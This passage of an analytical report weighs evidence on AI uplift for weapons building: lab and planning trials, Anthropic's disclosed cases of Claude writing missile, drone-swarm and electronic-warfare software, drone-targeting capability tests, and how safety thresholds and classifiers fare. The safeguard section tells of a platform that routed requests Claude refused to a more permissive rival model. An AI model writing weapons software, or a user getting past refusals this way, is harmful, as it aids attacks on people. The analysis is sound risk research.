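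One exercise in the computer study supports this explanation. Everybody received the key scientific paper at the start, and AI made no clear difference. The average score was 58% without it and 53% with it. This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for that exercise. But it makes sense that AI helps most where good sources are hard to find. It may add little to what the internet offers for common hardware, which has thousands of tutorials, but it could add much more for an obscure component with a confusing manual, such as the robot dog's sensors.

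#### What "no significant difference" means

The two studies also scored success differently. The computer study gave credit for each answer, while the laboratory trial's main measure required the same person to complete three difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people completed all three tasks that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. Given the actual success rate without AI, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

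Results on the smaller steps suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded stages. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. It still suggests that a modest benefit from mid-2025 models is more likely than none, and that an effect as large as the one in the computer study is unlikely.

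These results surprised the 77 forecasters and experts whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked to predict them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. After learning the real figures, the respondents expected 7% of the group with AI to finish in a repeat with 2026 models. That now looks rather low, given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about the newer models.

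#### What carries over to hardware

The computer study is reasonable evidence about the parts of a hardware project that people do at a desk, such as choosing components, reading data sheets and writing control software. It suggests that AI gives beginners large gains on these tasks, and larger gains if they let the AI do the work.

The laboratory trial comes closest to testing whether AI helps beginners build hardware. Its organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, so it cannot show whether beginners could have set up a workshop or bought what they needed. Failures are also harder to diagnose in living cells than in most hardware. Cells can die overnight for no visible reason, whereas a builder can keep examining a faulty circuit board. AI might therefore help more with electronics than it did with cells. The laboratory result may be a better guide to how much AI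 helps with parts that need precise machining.

Manual skill may also matter less as robots take over some of the work. In the experiments in *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments, while people designed the experiments and did the bench work.

### Amazon's study of four weapon classes

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, done for Amazon. The 527 participants only wrote plans, for invented scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group had internet search, another had an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised the plan with it. Sixty-seven experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

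AI counted as giving material uplift only if it raised a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who planned from scratch and for people who revised. Only the radiological class met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and the model no longer met the standard in a retest.

Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the class, as equal to or better than an expert's instruction. They did not rate plans made without AI this way, so the ratings cannot show what the AI added and are consistent with the finding of no material uplift in three classes. Some people using internet search without AI might have earned the same rating.

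Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would work. Experts greatly overestimated what novices could do in the laboratory trial, and they may have done so here. Amazon was also testing its own product, although it did report an unwelcome result.

The choice of participants limits the study more. For three of the four classes, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant subject and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in it. They reasoned that people with no training could not act on the AI's guidance, and that people with more training could already manage without it. Both are assumptions about the skill floor, which an uplift study should help to measure. The second assumption also excludes many specialists in adjacent fields. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, led by someone from a neighbouring branch of biology,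 suggests that trained people can still lack what they need.

For hardware, the study provides evidence only about planning, not building. Its most useful lesson may be how much the results varied. The same model, tested in the same way, gave material uplift in one class but not in the other three. In at least one class, it changed scores in opposite directions depending on whether people were starting or revising a plan. If results carry over so poorly between four related subjects, a biology trial is a poor substitute for an engineering trial.

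### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in which untrained people design, build and test a piece of hardware, some with AI and some with only the internet. Project Fetch assigned participants to groups at random and used real hardware, but the participants could program and did not have to build anything. The school students in Krupp and colleagues' study were novices, but all of them had access to AI.

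RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial of hacking skills that could serve as a model for hardware experiments. Researchers gave AI to half of 157 participants from different skill tiers. A hardware version could recruit novices, specialists in adjacent fields and experts, and randomly give half of each group AI. Everyone would get a page of requirements for a harmless device, such as a weather station, and no ready-made plans. The station would succeed if its readings agreed with a professional station's to within a set margin, a test the Oklahoma team's wind vane would have failed.

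Since Phase Two, such a trial would also need a group in which the AI makes every decision and the person only fetches parts, assembles them and reports what happens. Comparing this group with novices who use AI as they like would show whether a beginner's own judgement helps or hurts. If it makes no difference, the minimum skill needed to build that device is roughly the ability to follow instructions.

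The trial would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% requires about 200 people per group, so testing three skill levels with and without AI would take about 1,200. Smaller trials provide little conclusive evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-person trial at Los Alamos whose results leaned towards AI but were inconclusive.

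Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial of 1,200 people would cost about $15 million. The actual cost should be lower because most of the trial's costs were fixed, according to one of the researchers who ran it (METR, 2026). Scoring how far each person got, as Hong and colleagues also did, would reduce the number of participants needed.

The time a trial takes is harder to shorten. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. In medicine, the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). A hardware trial that started today could be out of date before its results were published. For biology, METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check quicker tests, or even continuing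 to recruit new participants as models appear. METR thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well.

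## AI in real weapons projects

Evidence about AI in weapons engineering comes from projects that somebody caught, because no trial could ethically ask untrained people to build a missile with an AI. The most detailed account is Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which describes six conventional-weapons cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. "Conventional" covers firearms, missiles, armed drones, bombs and other munitions, and the systems that aim and control them. The company found the cases among activity it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026.

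People used Claude to write software or specifications for weapons in four of the cases, and to buy goods and gather intelligence in the other two.

### Four projects and how far they got

A group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Anthropic's coding agent in place of human software engineers, mainly to write flight-control software. The group ran several copies of the agent at once, much as a lead engineer would run a small team, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the first one's code. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the users were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service, but says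 it could see only part of the programme.

A small freelance team in Russia began work in mid-May 2026 on a swarm of attack drones that could choose and strike targets, including people, without a human decision. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which did only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic believes the team had ties to a regional university with a federal research centre. The team claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this claim. The freelancers tested their software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards.

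One Claude user in China was developing a system to intercept torpedoes, and Anthropic thinks this person was associated with a defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the Chinese navy. Claude mostly wrote documents, including a specification, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a comparison with American systems. After each draft of the proposal, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next one. Claude also wrote parts of the control software and a plan for testing it.

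Another user in China was a defence researcher with apparent links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher built planning software for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar and communications. The software grew to about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. Partway through development, the researcher changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

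| Project | Prior skills | Access to hardware | Work given to AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket and missiles, Yemen | Expertise in the hardware and its built-in software | Yes, including a rocket to fire | Flight-control software, research, code review, simulation | One rocket test, which apparently failed |
| Drone swarm, Russia | Freelance developers with university ties | Circuit boards and small computers | Most of the software | Simulation, and code running on boards |
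| Anti-torpedo system, China | Probably close to a defence manufacturer | Probably through the manufacturer | Specification, proposal, some control software | Documents and partial software |
| Electronic-warfare planning, China | Defence researcher | Little needed, since the product was planning software | The whole software suite | Twelve versions of the software |

Only the Yemeni and Russian projects produced real hardware, and only the Yemeni group is known to have tested a weapon outdoors. But the last column shows where each project stood when Anthropic closed the accounts, and work may have continued after that. The Russian team had been working for three and a half months at most. The Yemeni group and the electronic-warfare researcher could both have carried on, because the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude and the researcher had connected the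 planning software to another AI model on a private network.

### Did AI bypass the expertise barrier?

In a November 2026 article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier*, Akash Shah argued that AI had lowered the expertise needed for weapons engineering. Shah reasons that armed groups outside government commonly lack trained software engineers, and that the Yemeni group got around this with a commercial coding agent. The Russian freelancers independently did something similar in a different conflict. Because armed groups tend to copy each other's tactics, Shah thinks more of them may do the same.

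Six weeks before Anthropic's disclosures, Klempner (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has held extremists back more than a lack of motive, because planning and carrying out an attack takes special knowledge, while wanting to cause mass harm does not. Klempner argued that AI is beginning to close this gap between intent and expertise.

If Anthropic's description is accurate, Shah is right about the software, because a group used an AI agent for work that would otherwise have required software engineers. The GNET article calls this the first publicly documented case on such a scale. It also says the purpose was to improve the precision and range of ballistic missiles, but nothing in the disclosure shows that either improved. The 2,000-kilometre range was a goal, and the only known flight test was of a different weapon and appears to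 have failed.

The two groups also probably do not show what people without expertise can do. The Russian freelancers developed software for a living. The Yemeni group worked in territory controlled by the Houthis, an armed movement that governs much of northern Yemen and had been firing missiles at other countries for years before 2026. Shalev (2026) points out in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO* that Anthropic never uses the word "Houthi". The Associated Press wrote only of users in Houthi-held Yemen. But a group working on three missile programmes there probably had at least the Houthis' permission.

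If so, the Houthis also had an unusually good supply of weapons. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* describes more than 800 missile and drone components that the organisation documented after seizures at sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds that Iranian material was still reaching the group. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* identifies four main supply channels and notes that many routes remain unknown. The Houthis were also hard to dislodge. Knights (2024), in *A Draw Is a Win*, judged that they appeared to have lost no senior leaders or territory since the war began. Most armed groups have none of these advantages, so what worked for the Houthis may not work for others.

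Anthropic writes that the people in all four projects already knew the hardware and firmware (the software built into a device) well and could get both. On this other reading, AI added to existing skill and did not create any new weapons makers.

That statement is a general summary, and Anthropic gives little case-by-case evidence for it. The company also has mixed motives, since it would prefer not to have helped amateurs build missiles but wants governments and other companies to take this kind of misuse seriously. On the same day, it published an evaluation of its models' weapons engineering abilities that tends to support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic says the results point largely towards "the enablement of low-resource groups by providing them with novel expertise", as well as towards helping states that are short of analysts and engineers.

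### One missing speciality

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different skills. Shah means the skill of writing flight-control software, and Anthropic means knowledge of the hardware and firmware. If a group knew the hardware and firmware but couldn't write the flight-control software, AI would be supplying one missing speciality to an otherwise capable team.

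This describes the Yemeni group well. Its members had rockets, somewhere to fire them and experience with the devices inside. They knew what the software was supposed to do, so they had what the IG writing experiment calls a short knowledge distance from the task. They could also judge at least one result for themselves, because they could see if a rocket went the wrong way.

Shah infers that the group was short of software engineers, but Anthropic says only that the group used its coding agent "in place of" them. The group may have had engineers and found the agent faster or cheaper. This matters for estimates of misuse, because AI may have made the software possible if the group had no engineers, but may only have saved time if it had some.

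The Yemeni group perhaps had a third option, which was to ask a foreign ally for a programmer. The Stimson Center reports that a United Nations panel of experts confirmed cooperation between the Houthis and al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, including smuggling and technical training, so people were also passing know-how between armed groups. If the Yemeni group could have found a programmer this way, the uplift from AI was smaller than the amount of code the AI wrote would suggest. A group without such allies would have gained more from the same code, but would also have been less likely to have a rocket.

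The failed test is weak evidence of how capable the team was. The users' quick return to Claude might mean nobody there could diagnose the failure, or just that asking was the fastest way to start. Experienced teams fail too, as the American weapons laboratory at Livermore did in its first two nuclear tests. Suppose first rocket tests fail half the time for well-rounded teams and nine times in ten for teams with a serious gap in their skills. One failure then multiplies the odds of such a gap by only 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5).

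The Russian team is a less clear case. Its members could program, but the swarm needed software for coordination, vision, sound detection and low-level control of chips, which are usually separate specialities. A handful of freelancers is unlikely to have been expert in all of them. AI may therefore have supplied several kinds of expertise, which would be a bigger change than replacing one kind of engineer. But the system would then be more likely to fail in areas that nobody on the team understood. The team had not reached the stage where such failures would appear, because code can run on a circuit board and still be unable to fly the drone.

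The anti-torpedo project looks more like a case of AI helping experts work faster. A manufacturer that sells to a navy already employs people who can write specifications, and Anthropic describes the benefit as shorter timelines for documents, software and review. The electronic-warfare researcher could belong in either group. This person evidently knew the subject but may not have been able to program. In that case, Claude supplied the missing expertise, since it worked on everything from the underlying logic to the user interface.

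The idea of a missing speciality fits one case well, another partly and a third possibly, but not the fourth. None of the four supports the stronger claim that AI lets people with no relevant background build advanced weapons. The Yemeni case is still worrying, because a group with a motive, materials and a place to test needs much less help from AI than a novice does.

### Buying, spying and stealing

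The two remaining cases concern other needs of a weapons programme. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, write tender documents and draft correspondence, probably on behalf of Russian government and defence customers. Software agents also looked up prices for roughly 40 items per tender, normally a laborious task for a clerk. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to detect because each request looks mundane.

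This case bears on the premise that difficulty getting materials does not stop would-be builders. AI probably does little to make scarce or closely watched materials easier to get, but part of the difficulty of buying things is office work, which AI does well. The person involved was a professional buyer with an employer and customers, so the case shows AI speeding up a company's purchasing rather than helping a novice get restricted goods.

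In the last case, a user in China used Claude to study foreign directed-energy weapons, such as those that disable drones with microwaves, and the companies that supply their parts. The user claimed to lead a three-person team of defence intelligence writers, and one of the resulting reports was 23 pages long. The aims included copying one of these weapons and developing defences against it. Reading public sources is far from building a microwave weapon, and this team also had relevant training.

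Programmes can also steal expertise. In the same report, Anthropic describes a suspected Russian state hacking group that used AI throughout its operations. The group stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. If AI makes stolen designs quicker to understand, states with hackers will benefit most. AI may also make it quicker to adapt a stolen design to local industry, as Soviet engineers had to do with the American atomic bomb, but there is no evidence yet on how much.

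### What the models can do alone

The companion evaluation tested how well AI models write flight software for small drones without human help. In the main test, Anthropic gave each model a written brief and a simulated drone, and asked for code that would steer the drone into a vehicle on a road. Each trial had 12 launches. After each launch, the model received flight records like those a human engineer would have and could revise its code. Each model completed five trials in each of nine settings, which varied the vehicle's movement, appearance and surroundings, for a total of 540 launches.

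| Model | Parked, highly visible vehicle | Vehicle at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

In the hardest settings, almost nothing worked. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys.

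These percentages include the early launches, when the code was still rough, so they are not the hit rates of the finished software. A model that missed six times, fixed its code and then hit six times would score 50%, although its final version had not missed. Models that find a solution quickly therefore score higher. Successive launches in a trial also share most of their code, so 60 launches in one setting are much weaker evidence than 60 independent attempts. The difference between 80% and 70% could easily be luck, but the difference between 20% and 0.7% over the whole test could not.

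Part of Opus 5's advantage seems to have come from better checking. It was the only model that wrote its own small simulation and tested its code in it before using up a launch. It also made smaller corrections, changing about 9% of its code per launch, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview. Experienced engineers have working habits like these that novices often lack, and the model followed them without being asked.

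Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from China, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, where its developer cannot monitor or block them. It hit the target about 9 times in 540 launches, compared with about 108 for Opus 5. The gap varied by task. In a second test, models had to release a dummy payload over a target. When the target was stationary, 83% of Kimi K3's flights came within five metres, as did nearly all of Opus 5's. In a third test, the drone had to reach a destination while its satellite navigation failed or gave false readings. Kimi K3 ended more than 100 metres away whenever there was interference. Opus 5 got within five metres on about a third of its flights when the signal dropped out, but it also did badly when the readings were subtly wrong. Anthropic warns against treating the lag of open-weight models as a lasting protection, and the payload result in particular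 supports that warning.

The evaluation measures what a model can do alone, not what a novice can achieve with it. Researchers wrote the brief, built the simulated drone, marked the target at the start and returned clean records after each flight. A novice would need a real drone and a safe place to fly it, and would have to notice when the drone behaved differently from the simulation. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly and that nothing replaces testing on hardware. In the separate Drone-Bench project, a model that did well in simulation flew a real drone into a wall.

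Anthropic nevertheless argues that the results are a lower bound on what the models could achieve with a person's help. The models had no internet access, no library of complete solutions and nobody to help them read the flight records, and a motivated person would provide all three. The argument is persuasive if that person understands the records, but less so for a beginner, because novices in the computer-based biology study often did worse with AI than the AI did alone. The simulated images were also much simpler than real ones, which made parts of the task easier than they would be outdoors. The results may therefore be a lower bound for writing software in simulation, but not for building a weapon.

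Simulation also differs from practice in how many attempts it allows. A model given 12 simulated launches can waste the first few without losing anything. Small drones are cheap enough that a builder might also crash several. A group that builds guided rockets loses one with every launch and may attract attention, so it gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. AI should therefore help more with cheap drones than with missiles, even if the software for both were equally difficult.

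### What one company can see

Because Anthropic published only its most notable cases, the absence of novices is hard to interpret. Suppose that 60 novices and 20 skilled groups tried to use Claude for weapons work, and that 1% of the novice attempts and 20% of the skilled attempts went far enough to be worth publishing. On average, 0.6 published cases would come from novices and 4 from skilled groups. A report with four skilled groups and no novices would then be unsurprising, even though novices outnumbered skilled groups three to one.

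Novices may also be easier to stop early. Discussing biology, Anthropic notes that openly stated malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. Someone who announces a plan to build a weapon is likely to be refused, leaving little for an investigator to describe. The report's five biology cases follow the same pattern as the weapons cases, since everyone involved was a working scientist, though Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm. The biology cases add little independent support because the same selection process produced both sets.

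An untrained person test-firing a guided rocket with Claude's help would have been the most notable case, and the company would have needed a special reason to leave it out of the report. The report is therefore some evidence that no novice got that far among the users the company detected. It doesn't cover users who went undetected or who chose another model.

Other companies' disclosures don't fill that gap. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities from its models. That supports the view that AI mainly amplifies existing skill, but the report covered more than 40 networks involved in activities such as scams, hacking and influence campaigns, and the models of October 2025 were much weaker than today's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that malicious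 users typically combine AI with older tools and sometimes use different models for different parts of an operation. If weapons builders do the same, any one company will see only fragments of their projects. OpenAI's June disclosure, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, concerned two groups of accounts running propaganda campaigns.

Google partly shares this limitation. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Google's own Gemini models, the group's research, and investigations by Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations after they have been hacked. The November edition (2026) also covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini. Google can therefore see beyond its own platform, but it mostly sees hacking, because hacked companies ask for help and a missile workshop has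 no victim to do so until somebody uses the missile. The closest thing to weapons work in Google's earlier disclosures may be from January 2025, when it said that Iranian state-backed users had researched defence organisations with Gemini, which is reconnaissance rather than engineering (Iran International, *Google says Iran-backed hackers use its Gemini AI for research*).

In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports obtaining attack plans from four leading AI services in less than 12 hours each. It judged the plans viable after research and interviews with experts. GAO says that AI is empowering less skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge. Its test supports only part of this, because the users were government investigators and GAO did not compare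 the plans with what the same people could have found using a search engine. Like Amazon's study of weapons planning, the test provides evidence only about documents, since nobody carried out any step of the plans.

Governments, UN panels and independent investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. The components that Conflict Armament Research examined show what reached the Houthis, but investigators cannot tell from a missile part whether a person or an AI wrote the code it ran. Anthropic, by contrast, could see the code and the questions put to Claude, but not the workshop or, for the most part, what happened to the weapons. It says it has shared information about the Yemeni group with public- and private-sector partners. If investigators recover one of the group's rockets with its software intact, they could compare that software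 with what Claude wrote.

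## What the evidence means for estimates of misuse

In the disclosed cases, the people using AI for weapons work already had rockets, circuit boards or, probably, an employer in the defence business. Most people who might want a weapon have none of these. The access argument's fourth premise, that materials, manufacture and testing do not stop such people, is nearly true for a 3D-printed pistol but false for a nuclear weapon in almost every case. Printers and plastic are cheap, and testing a pistol takes a second. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists fissile material and specialised equipment as physical barriers and says that the necessary information is classified.

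Most advanced weapons are somewhere between the two, so the premise has to be tested for a particular builder.

### Three builders and what holds them back

The table gives rough judgements for builders who have an AI agent and want an advanced conventional weapon, such as a guided one.

| Possible limit | Lone novice | Small skilled group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Severe in the workshop, less so at the desk | One or two missing specialities | A few rare specialists |
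| Money | Severe for anything large | Moderate | Slight |
| Materials | Severe beyond ordinary shop goods | Often the main limit | Moderate, mostly for goods from abroad |
| Manufacture | Severe | Moderate | Slight, except for the most advanced chips and engines |
| Testing | Severe | Few sites and few spare devices | Slight, though other states may notice |
| Secrecy | Easy until the builder buys or tests something unusual | Harder with every new member | Easy at home, harder when buying abroad |
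| Motive | Very few people want to try | Present by definition | Often the main limit |

For novices, AI has shifted the difficulty from designing a device to building it. Design help is now cheap, as Hsu's $9.80 processor showed. But very few beginners in the biology trial finished its core laboratory tasks, with or without AI, although newer models would probably have helped them more. AI could also change how many people try, because some who would once have given up during the design stage may now get far enough to start buying parts.

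A skilled group gets more from the same assistant because it can use what the assistant produces. It may also be able to stay smaller. Suppose each member has a 2% chance per year of giving the project away, by talking or by attracting attention. A team of 20 then has a 33% chance of exposure each year (1 − 0.98²⁰), and a team of four has an 8% chance. If AI agents replace the other 16 people, the project becomes considerably harder to find, even if the weapon is no better. Access to materials and test sites still limits the group, and money does not guarantee success, as Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological programme showed.

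States can usually pay for whatever they lack, so AI mostly affects how soon they get a weapon and how good it is. Even the time saved may be small. If a programme needs eight years to produce its material and the design work is done during that time, an AI that halves the design time does not make the weapon ready any sooner. Many states that could build a given weapon have decided not to, and a better design assistant gives them little reason to change their minds.

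### Success as a product of stages

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. Nearly everything else on board was working. The economist Michael Kremer took the accident as the model for *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which is about products that a single badly done task can ruin. In Kremer's theory, the expected value of the product depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. A skilled worker is therefore worth most alongside other skilled workers. Kremer used this to explain differences in wages between firms and countries, but the same arithmetic applies to a weapons project:

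chance of success = design × software × making × testing

Each term is the builder's chance of getting through that stage, provided the earlier ones went well. The following numbers are invented:

| Builder | Design | Software | Making | Testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.005% |
| Novice with AI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.72% |
| Skilled group without AI | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8.8% |
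| Skilled group with AI | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 23.5% |

AI multiplies the novice's chance of success by 144 and the group's by only 2.7, but it raises the novice's chance by 0.715 percentage points and the group's by 14.7. The group gains more from a smaller relative improvement because its other stages are strong. Kremer made the same point about skilled workers.

If there are 20 such groups, AI adds 20 × 0.147 = 2.94 expected successes among them. It adds 0.00715 for each novice who tries. AI therefore adds more successes among novices than among the groups only if more than about 411 novices try (2.94 ÷ 0.00715), and nobody knows how many do.

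The figure of 411 also depends heavily on how much AI helps the novice. If AI raised the chances of success in design and software to 0.3 each instead of 0.6, it would take about 1,680 novices to match the groups. At 0.9, it would take about 180. Even with perfect designs and software, this novice would fail 98% of the time, because making and testing together succeed only 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1). For a weapon like this one, materials, manufacture and testing stop nearly all novices, so the premise fails.

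It can hold for cheaper devices, such as small drones, because the builder can try again. If each test has an independent 10% chance of working, 20 tests give an 88% chance that at least one works, and the novice's overall chance of success with AI rises from 0.72% to 6.3%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a beginner who can't tell why a test failed may repeat the same mistake. An AI that reads the test records could help the beginner find the cause.

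### Unequal harm and linked stages

The calculation so far counts every success as equally harmful. A group that can build a guided rocket would probably do more damage than an individual with a crude device. If the group's success does ten times the harm of a novice's, novices matter more only when more than about 4,100 of them try. But a novice who attacks a crowd could do more harm than a group that fires at a military target. If the group's success does half the harm of a novice's, the threshold falls to about 206.

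For states, the estimate needs another term, the chance that they use the weapon. A new missile may sit in a silo for 30 years, or it may change what the state dares to do without ever being fired. Counting successful weapons projects is little help in predicting either outcome.

The other weak point is the assumption that success at one stage is independent of success at the other. Multiplying the chances for each stage is exact for one builder whose chances are known, but it can go wrong when the numbers are averages over many people, because novices who are good with tools are probably better than average at both making and testing. Suppose one novice in ten is a capable tinkerer, with a 0.9 chance of making the device and a 0.8 chance of testing it successfully, while the other nine each have chances of about 0.12 and 0.02. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1, but the average chance of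 getting through both stages is 7.4% instead of 2%, and about 110 novices are enough to match the 20 groups.

Similar differences among the skilled groups would matter less, because their chances are already high. With averages of 0.7 and 0.6, at most 60% of groups could pass both stages, compared with 42% if the stages are independent. For novices, the share could rise at most fivefold, from 2% to 10%. Assuming independence therefore tends to understate the danger from novices in particular. It also hides which novices are dangerous. In this version, 97% of the novices' successes come from tinkerers, who are counted as novices despite years of practice in a home workshop.

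Stages of a project can also affect each other. A group may struggle to diagnose a failed test if none of its members understands the software the AI wrote. But its chance of getting through testing would have to fall from 0.6 to about 0.23 before the group was worse off than without AI.

### Whom the safety thresholds describe

AI companies publish thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. Each threshold is in effect a short threat model, since it describes who might misuse the model and for what.

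| Document | Less skilled users | Experts and well-equipped teams | Conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background making known chemical or biological weapons | Teams that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist to make new ones | Weapons development named under automated research, but not tested there |
| OpenAI | People with a basic relevant background making known chemical or biological threats | Experts creating a new kind of threat, or a model doing the whole job alone | No category |
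| Google | Low- to medium-resourced actors, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | No separate level | No category |
| EU code | Lower barriers to such attacks | Greater impact of such attacks | Only as a possible source of risk |

None of the company thresholds is about novices in the sense used here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which could include many adjacent specialists. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sorts people by resources and does not mention skill.

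Anthropic's higher threshold is close to the view that AI fills gaps in skilled teams. It applies to a programme that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities but lacks one of the few hundred people in the world who know how to design the weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for that person. A March 2025 version covered help to moderately resourced state programmes, and the company revised the wording in May 2026 to fit the threat better, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

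OpenAI's 2026 framework places lowering barriers for experts in the lowest of its three tiers, along with giving a minimal advantage over a search engine. In the invented example, that ordering would be a mistake, because modest help to 20 skilled groups added more successes than dramatic help to 400 novices. The ordering makes more sense for biology if almost any success is catastrophic and the number of possible novices is very large.

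Conventional weapons fall outside most of this, partly because of how the companies define severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which one guided rocket would not normally cause. It also requires that the harm be impossible today without advanced AI, and armies already have guided rockets. The 2026 framework sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A conventional missile could exceed that, but the framework has no category for such weapons. OpenAI (2026) says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach.

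The companies may still prohibit weapons work for which they have set no threshold. Anthropic closed the accounts in its weapons cases under its ordinary rules of use, and it has tested its models' ability to write drone software. But without a threshold, there is no advance commitment to run such tests on each new model and strengthen the safeguards if the results are bad. Even where thresholds exist, the commitments are limited. Anthropic promises to keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the demand for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely is now a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone.

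Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* also lists "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" among the possible sources of risk that companies should consider. A company could therefore decide that help with missile software is a risk it has to manage, but only if it first concludes that the risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. A model that thousands of people could misuse fits those tests better than one that helps a single group outside Europe.

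### Refusals and customer checks

If novices are the main danger, the obvious safeguard is a model that refuses dangerous requests. Companies also use classifiers, separate models that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. In 2024 Anthropic described a system in which a small, cheap model would scan everything and pass suspicious conversations to a stronger one. Refusals and classifiers work best on people who state their aims openly, and these people are often beginners.

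The value of safeguards depends on the number of novices. Suppose safeguards prevent 90% of the successes that AI adds among novices but only 20% of those it adds among skilled groups, who are better at hiding their purpose. With 1,000 novices and 20 skilled groups, the safeguards would prevent about 70% of all the added successes, but with 100 novices and the same 20 groups, they would prevent only about a third.

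The biology cases in Anthropic's September report show that safeguards can limit the help a company's own models give. But refusals can also push a determined customer to another company, unless all companies refuse the same requests. Classifiers confined one researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. In another case, a platform serving virologists sent the requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

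Classifiers that block weapons builders also block legitimate engineers by mistake. If a million engineers and 100 weapons builders use the same service, a classifier that catches 90% of the builders and wrongly flags 1% of the engineers will block 90 builders and 10,000 engineers. If a second, more careful check clears 95% of those engineers and still catches 90% of the remaining builders, 500 engineers and 81 builders will stay blocked, or about six engineers for every builder. Many of the blocked engineers would probably work on things like crop-spraying drones, whose control software has a lot in common with a weapon's.

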